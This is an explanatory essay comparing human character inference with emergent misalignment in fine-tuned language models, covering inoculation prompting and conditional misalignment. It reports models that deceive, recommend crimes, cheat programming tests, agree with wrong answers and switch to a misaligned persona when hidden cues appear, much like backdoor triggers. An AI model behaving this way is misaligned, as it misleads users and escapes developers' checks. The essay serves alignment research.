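The gain on the alignment questions was small, but the model started at 94 and most of the 6 points it could still gain were gained. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned a different model on bad medical advice, its score on those questions fell by 46 points, more than ten times the gain from the good examples. The two changes aren't directly comparable, because the first model had so little room to improve and because the models and training methods differed.

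Domingues and colleagues adjust for part of the problem. If a model misbehaves at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterward, they measure the change as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

This measure divides Δ, the change in the misbehavior rate, by 1 − r, the room left for getting worse, where r is the rate before fine-tuning. An improvement should be divided by r instead, because r is the room left for improvement. For example, if good examples reduce a model's misbehavior from 2% of its answers to zero, Δ is only −0.02 even though the improvement is complete.

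In the same study, fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts produced changes close to zero. For most kinds of misconduct, this could be because the good examples had no effect or because the models had no room to improve. But the models started with deception rates between 46% and 70%, so deception could have fallen substantially. A fall from 60% to 30% would have given a Δ of −0.75 for deception and lowered the average over eight behaviors by about 0.09. An average near zero therefore suggests that the good examples didn't reduce deception much, so a lack of room to improve is probably not the whole explanation.

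### Starting from a misaligned model

A better test would start with a model that behaves badly. Evans told Qureshi that he would expect training such a model on very ethical examples in one narrow area to make it more ethical in other areas too. He thinks the effect would be symmetrical in that sense.

Diagnosticity predicts that good examples also shift the estimate of character, but more slowly than bad ones. If the starting probabilities in the coding example are reversed, so that a helpful character has a probability of only 1%, each secure program roughly doubles the odds that the character is helpful. It takes seven secure programs to raise the probability above 50%, whereas two insecure programs were enough to lower it from 98.9% to 3%. Thousands of independent examples would be decisive even if each were weak evidence, so the asymmetry should be clearest when there are few examples.

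Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then on secure code. The misalignment disappeared entirely within just 200 examples of secure code. The number is 120 in OpenAI's summary.

This fits the Bayesian account poorly. An observer who used the earlier wallet probabilities would need about 27,000 returned wallets to make up for 6,000 stolen ones, and the order would make no difference. Order matters in fine-tuning, because later examples can undo the effects of earlier ones. The model had also been well aligned before it was trained on the insecure code, and returning to a familiar pattern may be much easier than learning a new one.

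Vaugrante's experiment is better matched because it fine-tuned models on 800 wrong answers and then on 800 correct answers to the same questions. The wrong answers raised harmfulness by 0.64, and the correct ones lowered it by 0.28. The gap resembles a negativity effect, but most of it came from the smaller models. In the full-sized GPT-4.1, the correct answers lowered harmfulness from 0.80 to 0.18. The experiment also scored only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, so a model could still score badly even if nine of the ten had improved.

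A misaligned model can recover without morally good examples. Tagade and colleagues made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on unpopular tastes in art and music. Further training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general knowledge questions or exercises in recognizing its own writing each reduced average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. General knowledge questions worked about as well as good advice, so the model may have been losing the effects of the bad training rather than inferring a better character from the new examples. The results varied more in two other models, where good advice usually worked best.

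A better test of Evans's prediction would use a model that had never been aligned. Good behavior would then be new to it, just as bad behavior is new to an ordinary assistant.

### Good behavior may simply be fragile

Fine-tuning on almost anything might disturb good behavior a little. Let g be the benefit that good examples bring through their content, b the harm that bad ones do, and d the damage from any further training. Then

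change after good examples = g − d

change after bad examples = −(b + d)

Suppose the content of good examples improves a model by 10 points, the content of bad examples worsens it by 10, and fine-tuning itself worsens it by 4 whatever the content. Good examples would then improve the model by 6 points overall and bad ones would worsen it by 14, even though the content mattered equally.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. The answers with the most votes caused broad misalignment, though the most down-voted answers caused more. Popular forum answers may differ a lot from an assistant's usual replies, so training on them may disturb the model even when they are right. In the matched controls that Domingues and colleagues used, by contrast, good answers did almost no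 damage, so general fragility to fine-tuning can't be the main reason for the misalignment in that study.

Evans gave Qureshi another reason why changes tend to be for the worse. Developers want a very particular kind of assistant, and there are many ways to differ from it. An assistant could admire dictators, or care only about making paperclips. If fine-tuning pushes a model in an arbitrary direction, it will more often lead to bad behavior than to even better behavior. Unkelbach and his colleagues made a similar observation about people, arguing that good things are more alike than bad ones.

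Researchers have proposed other explanations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) holds that narrow fine-tuning erodes the internal structures that earlier safety training created. That doesn't easily explain why Wang and colleagues found just as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to excessive training, because it appeared after models had nearly finished learning the task and stopping early often avoided it. Zhang and Weckauff's team summarize work that suggests training reaches general misconduct more efficiently and stably than misconduct confined to one subject.

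### Is wrong advice malicious or incompetent?

To apply diagnosticity, researchers have to know whether a bad example is evidence about morality or competence. Wrong medical advice could come from a doctor who wants to hurt a patient or from one who doesn't know enough medicine. Bad examples should carry more weight than good ones in judgments of morality, but less in judgments of competence.

Models seem to generalize from wrong advice largely as if it came from someone of bad character. After training on it, they recommend crimes, which ordinary incompetence doesn't explain. One reason may be that GPT-4o can answer most of the questions correctly. A doctor who knows the right dose and gives the wrong one is dishonest, not incompetent. A dishonest expert may therefore be more likely than an honest beginner to give the answers in the training examples.

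The comparison between subtle and obvious errors offers some support. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment in models trained on subtle errors, which a person might use to deceive someone, than in models trained on obvious ones. Many of the obvious errors were cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. But models trained on obvious errors also gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the team excluded as incoherent, and that exclusion may account for part of the difference.

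Tagade and colleagues found that training on unpopular tastes caused serious misalignment. This result is harder to explain, because disliking a famous painting is neither wicked nor incompetent. Perhaps a model associates unusual tastes with a general contempt for norms, or perhaps unusual data of any kind disrupts the assistant's character.

Wrong mathematical answers should be the clearest case of incompetence, but the evidence conflicts on whether fine-tuning on them causes broad misalignment. It did in GPT-4o. In the open models that Domingues and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on one set of wrong answers produced no misaligned replies to Betley's eight questions, although it increased deception on a larger set of questions.

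### Crossing morality with competence

Diagnosticity and general fragility make different predictions about which examples will spread further, so an experiment could separate them. Researchers could fine-tune four copies of a model, one each on dishonest advice, unusually honest advice, incompetent work and brilliant work. They would then test each copy's honesty and skill in subjects that the examples hadn't covered.

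| Explanation | Honesty | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosticity | Bad examples | Good examples |
| General fragility | Bad examples | Bad examples |

If fine-tuning on dishonest advice spread further than fine-tuning on honest advice, and incompetent work also spread further than brilliant work, that would be evidence against diagnosticity. If brilliant work spread further than incompetent work, fragility would be a poor explanation, just as a uniform negative bias in people is a poor explanation for the positivity effect for competence.

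The incompetent examples should contain honest mistakes, made with visible effort and appropriate doubt, or the model might again learn from them as it would from lies. They might come from a much weaker model's sincere attempts at difficult problems. The brilliant examples should be hard enough that an unskilled person would almost never produce them.

A change in character can make a model truthful in every subject, but it can't give the model the ability to prove harder theorems. Fine-tuning on excellent chemistry answers might therefore fail to improve a model's mathematics for reasons unrelated to diagnosticity. Researchers could avoid this problem by starting with a capable model that had been trained to do mediocre work in every subject. If a few excellent chemistry answers then restored its mathematics, they would have changed only the kind of assistant it was acting as, since it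 already had the ability. The honesty tests would need a similar starting point, with a model that lies about half the time, so that it had as much room to improve as to decline.

Researchers would also have to measure both outcomes in all four copies, because training in one domain can affect the other. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a model for good conduct across many subjects, its score on a difficult software engineering test rose by 7.1 percentage points. In Tagade's experiment, training a misaligned model on general knowledge questions, which contain no moral lesson, made it behave well again.

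## Is a bad act discounted when the situation called for it?

Suppose Dana's manager had asked her to write a false taxi claim so that he could teach new staff how to spot one. The claim would still be false, but people who knew about the request would not think her dishonest. Psychologists call it discounting when people draw a weaker conclusion about character from an act because the situation also explains it. People often discount too little, and they seem especially reluctant to discount immoral acts. Language models also generalize less from bad examples when the prompt asked for the bad behavior, though possibly for a different reason.

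### Inferring a trait from an act

In 1965 Edward Jones and Keith Davis published the first systematic model of how people infer traits from behavior. They called an inference correspondent if the trait matched the act, as when an observer sees a man behave rudely and concludes that he is rude. An act best supports such an inference when the person was free to do something else and the alternatives differed in few ways. If a woman has two job offers that are alike except that one is near her parents, taking that one suggests she wants to live near them.

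Harold Kelley extended the idea in 1967 with the discounting principle, which holds that an observer shouldn't credit one cause with an effect when another plausible cause is present. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, compare the observer to someone watching a balloon rise. On a still day the balloon probably contains helium, but on a windy day the wind may be lifting it instead.

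Jones and Victor Harris tested this in 1967 with essays for or against Fidel Castro, then Cuba's leader. They told some participants that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others that a debate coach had assigned it. Although an assigned essay is no evidence of what its writer believes, participants still thought the writer agreed with it to some extent. They drew much stronger conclusions when the writer had chosen freely. Many later experiments found the same. Gilbert and Malone call this the correspondence bias, the tendency to infer lasting dispositions from behavior that the situation can fully explain.

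"The Correspondence Bias" (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) argues that at least four errors lead observers to infer a trait from behavior that the situation explains. Observers may not know about the pressure a person was under, or may underestimate how strongly it affects people. Knowing about the pressure can also make an ambiguous act look more extreme than it was. Observers may also infer the trait first and then correct too little for the situation. None of these errors is specific to bad acts, so the correspondence bias alone doesn't explain why bad acts count for more than good ones.

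### Pressure to do good and pressure to do wrong

Reeder and Brewer's schema model also predicts that people will discount good acts more than bad ones when the situation called for them. If dishonest people act honestly whenever it suits them, but honest people hardly ever act dishonestly, then pressure can explain away an honest act more easily than a dishonest one. Reeder and Spores reported this pattern in 1983, finding that situational pressure weakened the conclusions people drew from moral acts more than those they drew from immoral ones.

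The wallet example shows why. The next table uses invented probabilities for four situations and assumes the observer starts from even odds. Its first row repeats the earlier numbers.

| Situation | Honest person returns the wallet | Dishonest person returns it | Belief in honesty if returned | Belief in honesty if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wallet, nobody watching | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
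| A police officer is watching | 99% | 95% | 51% | 17% |
| The wallet is full of cash | 92% | 20% | 82% | 9% |
| A gang threatens to hurt the finder unless he hands it over | 10% | 2% | 83% | 48% |

In the first three rows, an observer who sees the finder return the wallet is 51% to 82% sure that the finder is honest, depending on the situation. If the finder doesn't return it, the observer is 9% to 17% sure. The temptation of the cash mainly changes what dishonest people do, so it makes a return stronger evidence of honesty but doesn't excuse a theft.

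The gang's threat is different because it changes what honest people do, and people think almost no worse of a finder who gives in to it. Whether pressure excuses a bad act therefore depends on whether it would lead a good person to do the same.

Experiments on obedience fit this account better than the claim that nothing excuses an immoral act. In an example from *asymmetrical attributions*, a doctor asks a nurse to give a patient an unapproved drug. People hold the nurse more responsible if she complied for a promised raise than if she complied to avoid a pay cut. Gary Wells first reported a difference of this kind in 1980, and Reeder and Spores replicated it. The raise and the threatened cut both come from the situation, so simply discounting for outside pressure wouldn't explain the difference.

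Other evidence is divided. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* reports that in Trafimow and Trafimow's 1999 experiments, the situation affected judgments of people who broke imperfect duties, but not of people who broke perfect ones, such as the duty to tell the truth. Yet the accountant who apologized for dishonesty regained more trust when she blamed circumstances. Either the circumstances made her dishonesty count for less, or students merely preferred an applicant who didn't accept all the blame.

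To reconcile such results, Reeder and his colleagues argued in 2002 that what an aggressive act reveals about someone's morality depends on the motive observers see behind it. Suppose one man punches someone who hit him first, and another man throws the same punch because a stranger offered him $500. The situation prompted both punches, but the second suggests that the man would hurt people for money. On this account, observers use the situation to work out why someone acted, so a situation that points to a selfish motive can make an act look worse.

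### Insecure code for a class

Betley and colleagues made a similar comparison when they fine-tuned models on insecure code, keeping the act the same but changing the reason for it. For a control, they kept the assistant's insecure programs but rewrote the users' messages to request such code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class.

Models fine-tuned on this control did not become broadly misaligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on the original examples. They repeated the control with GPT-4.1, and across seven training runs the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions.

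The code was the same in both sets, so it can't explain the difference. Betley's team suggested that a request can explain the assistant's behavior without malicious intent. In the earlier coding example, an undisclosed security hole had a likelihood ratio of 50 in favor of malice. If a teacher asks for a hole, helpful and malicious assistants will both supply one nearly every time, so the ratio is close to 1 and the code is almost no evidence of whether the assistant is malicious.

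Two referees disagreed about this interpretation in the *Peer Review File* for the team's *Nature* article. One thought the control was evidence that fine-tuning in effect infers the motives behind an output and strengthens them. The other objected that the mention of a class might simply be a strong contextual cue, and that the model need not have perceived deception in one case or its absence in the other. Betley and colleagues replied by pointing to the pattern Wang's team had found inside misaligned models. That pattern supports the idea that bad examples bring out a bad character, but it doesn't show why the request prevented this.

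### Asking for the behavior in order to prevent it

Two teams turned the same idea into a training method in 2025 and agreed to call it inoculation prompting. It is useful when a set of examples teaches something developers want along with something they don't. The method has four steps:

1. Identify the unwanted behavior in the examples.
2. Add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for that behavior, leaving the example replies unchanged.
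3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Remove the instruction when testing or using the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried inoculation on harmless habits. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, it learned both habits. When the training prompts included an instruction to always respond in Spanish, 75% of its later replies to other questions were in English in capital letters. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, 96% were in Spanish with ordinary capitalization. These tests asked for concise replies, and without that request the 75% fell to 35%.

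The team then used a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, programs that exploited flaws in how they were scored, and unpopular tastes in art, music and literature. The instruction almost eliminated broad misalignment in GPT-4.1 for all three. But the model still wrote insecure code when asked for ordinary programs, so inoculation limited how far the bad behavior spread without removing it.

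Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether models could still learn useful skills. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model only on programs that cheated to pass the one test in the prompt and would fail on other inputs. With two of the four inoculation instructions, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. The team suggests that the model learned to write working Python from the examples without learning to cheat as much.

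They also studied what makes a good instruction, measuring how strongly each candidate brought out the unwanted behavior before fine-tuning and how well it later prevented the model from learning that behavior.

| Unwanted behavior | What the instruction asked for | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on programming tests | Code that passes only the given test | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Higher ratings for those reviews | 0.90 |
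| Agreeing with wrong answers to mathematics problems | Treating the user's answer as correct | 0.57 |
| Insulting replies on a debate forum | A mean or harassing reply | 0.69 |

Discounting predicts these correlations, because the more strongly an instruction would lead any assistant to misbehave, the less the misbehavior reveals about this one. But inoculation can be sensitive to small changes in wording. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's answer were correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way, a difference that would hardly matter to a person. Developers also have to know what behavior to ask for, and early experiments suggested that the effect may weaken as training continues.

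Anthropic has used the method in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% when models learned to exploit flaws in reinforcement learning tasks.

### Behavior that comes back

Nearly all of these results come from tests that included neither the inoculation instruction nor anything else resembling the training examples. When Dubiński and colleagues put some features of the training examples back, they found what they call conditional misalignment, broad bad behavior that appears only when a prompt contains certain cues.

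In their clearest demonstration, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. One in five was a fish or seafood recipe with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, but it gave some when the team changed the questions to involve the sea or seafood. When a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% when the user asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user asked for historical guests to invite to a seafood dinner party.

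The same thing happened after several kinds of training that seemed to prevent or cure misalignment. The coding cue in the table was an instruction to the model to put its answer into a Python code template.

| Training | Cue | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | Coding template | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Coding template | Near zero | 0.4% |
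| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | Wording about preparing a class | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | Wording about preparing a class | Not the main test | 0.3% |

The second row is relevant to the earlier finding that a few hundred examples of secure code made GPT-4o's misalignment disappear, because a model can pass the standard tests and still misbehave in contexts that resemble its bad training. After 10,000 good conversations, though, the model misbehaved in such contexts in only about one answer in 250, so the good examples had removed most of the conditional misbehavior too.

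Inoculated models have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about a malicious, evil assistant. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers even under innocent instructions, such as to be truthful. Those instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one fine-tuned on secure code.

They also returned to the 90 harmless facts about Hitler. Without inoculation, models fine-tuned on those facts called themselves Hitler in 31% of replies when the prompt used the same unusual format as the training questions. When the team added an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, the rate fell to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. When they put the instruction back in the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even an instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character often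 made the models call themselves Hitler again. With a differently worded inoculation, only prompts very close to it had this effect, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the wording.

### An innocent motive or a learned cue?

The control with requested insecure code could have worked in two ways. On the motive account, the model attributes the bad behavior to the request, so training does little to worsen its character. On the cue account, the model learns to behave badly, but mainly when it sees cues that accompanied the bad examples.

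Conditional misalignment is hard to explain by motive alone. The class-like wording in the third row of the table included a note that the answer would contain no intentional errors. An assistant that had written insecure code only to help a teacher would have no reason to misbehave under that wording, yet one model, asked about gender roles, replied that women belong in the kitchen. A model instructed never to adopt an unexpected character would have even less reason to claim to be Hitler.

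The most effective instructions also don't supply an innocent motive. Dana's manager would trust her less in every part of her job if he learned that she was malicious and evil, but attaching those words to a model's bad examples keeps the bad behavior from spreading. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction gives the model another explanation for examples it would otherwise attribute to malice. An assistant told to be evil may only be following instructions, like a student whose debate coach assigned the essay on Castro. The motive account can explain this result only if obedience counts as an innocent motive.

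A pure cue account doesn't easily explain another result from Tan and colleagues. They also attached a placebo instruction to every insecure program, telling the model that it writes code for users and that users often ask for code. This instruction was as reliable a cue as the others, because it accompanied every bad example, but it didn't prevent broad misalignment. To prevent misalignment, an instruction has to make the bad behavior more expected, not just accompany it.

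Tan and colleagues propose an explanation for both findings that doesn't involve motives. Fine-tuning changes a model more when the example reply is one the model was unlikely to produce. If the instruction already makes insecure code likely, training changes the model less, and the changes it does make can remain tied to the instruction.

Two of their other experiments support this. In one, they first trained a model to answer in Spanish whenever its instructions began "You are Bob". Putting "You are Bob" before Spanish examples then worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly, although the name gives no reason to speak Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters worked less well. In the other experiment, fine-tuning on lists of numbers written by a model that loved owls made a second model more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal. An instruction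 to *hate* owls prevented this, but one to love birds did not. Since an instruction to hate owls gives no reason to prefer them, it probably worked because it mentioned owls.

Some evidence still suggests that reasons matter. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, and when they restored the inoculation instruction, 18.4% of the model's answers were misaligned. The rate fell to 3.1% when the training examples included written reasoning, which could explain that the user wanted a wrong answer. But it also fell, to 6.3%, when the team used answers from the same reasoning model and deleted the reasoning, so most of the improvement came from something other than the explanation, perhaps the format or the answers themselves.

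The cues also involve more than shared words. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the activations that different prompts produce. Prompts that bring the unwanted behavior back more strongly produce activations closer to those of the inoculation context, and this similarity predicts their strength better than text similarity does. A model might therefore respond to the general kind of situation, which is closer to what an observer does than matching words is.

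An experiment could separate motive from expectation by pairing bad training examples with requests that have either a decent or a cruel purpose. Some users would ask for insecure code to teach a class, and others to rob pensioners. If both requests made insecure code equally likely before training, Tan's mechanism predicts that they would limit misalignment equally well. The motive account predicts that the cruel request would limit misalignment less, because a decent assistant would refuse it.

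### How models and people differ

People can also form conditional impressions. Dana's manager might decide that she is honest with clients but not with expenses, and check only her receipts. He would base that exception on something that could plausibly affect honesty, such as money or the chance of being caught. The models' exceptions can depend on a fishing trip or the layout of an answer. When the models misbehave in those contexts, they do so in many ways, as if a different character had taken over, whereas the manager would expect at most another false claim from Dana.

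The difference matters for safety because nobody can list every cue in advance. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation instruction as a known trigger and describes further training that restores it and teaches the model to answer as it did without the instruction. This addresses the instruction developers wrote, but prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning can also act as triggers, so the paper also tests paraphrases and indirect prompts.

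It is also unclear whether models, like the people Reeder and Spores studied, discount good acts done under pressure more than bad ones. The experiments with Spanish and capital letters suggest that inoculation can suppress any habit an instruction describes, including good ones. Researchers could test for a difference by running the proposed comparison of honest and dishonest advice with and without an instruction asking for that kind of advice. If models discount as people do, the instruction should weaken the effect of the honest examples more than that of the dishonest ones. If an example matters less only because the model already expected it, two instructions that make their examples equally expected should weaken both effects about equally.
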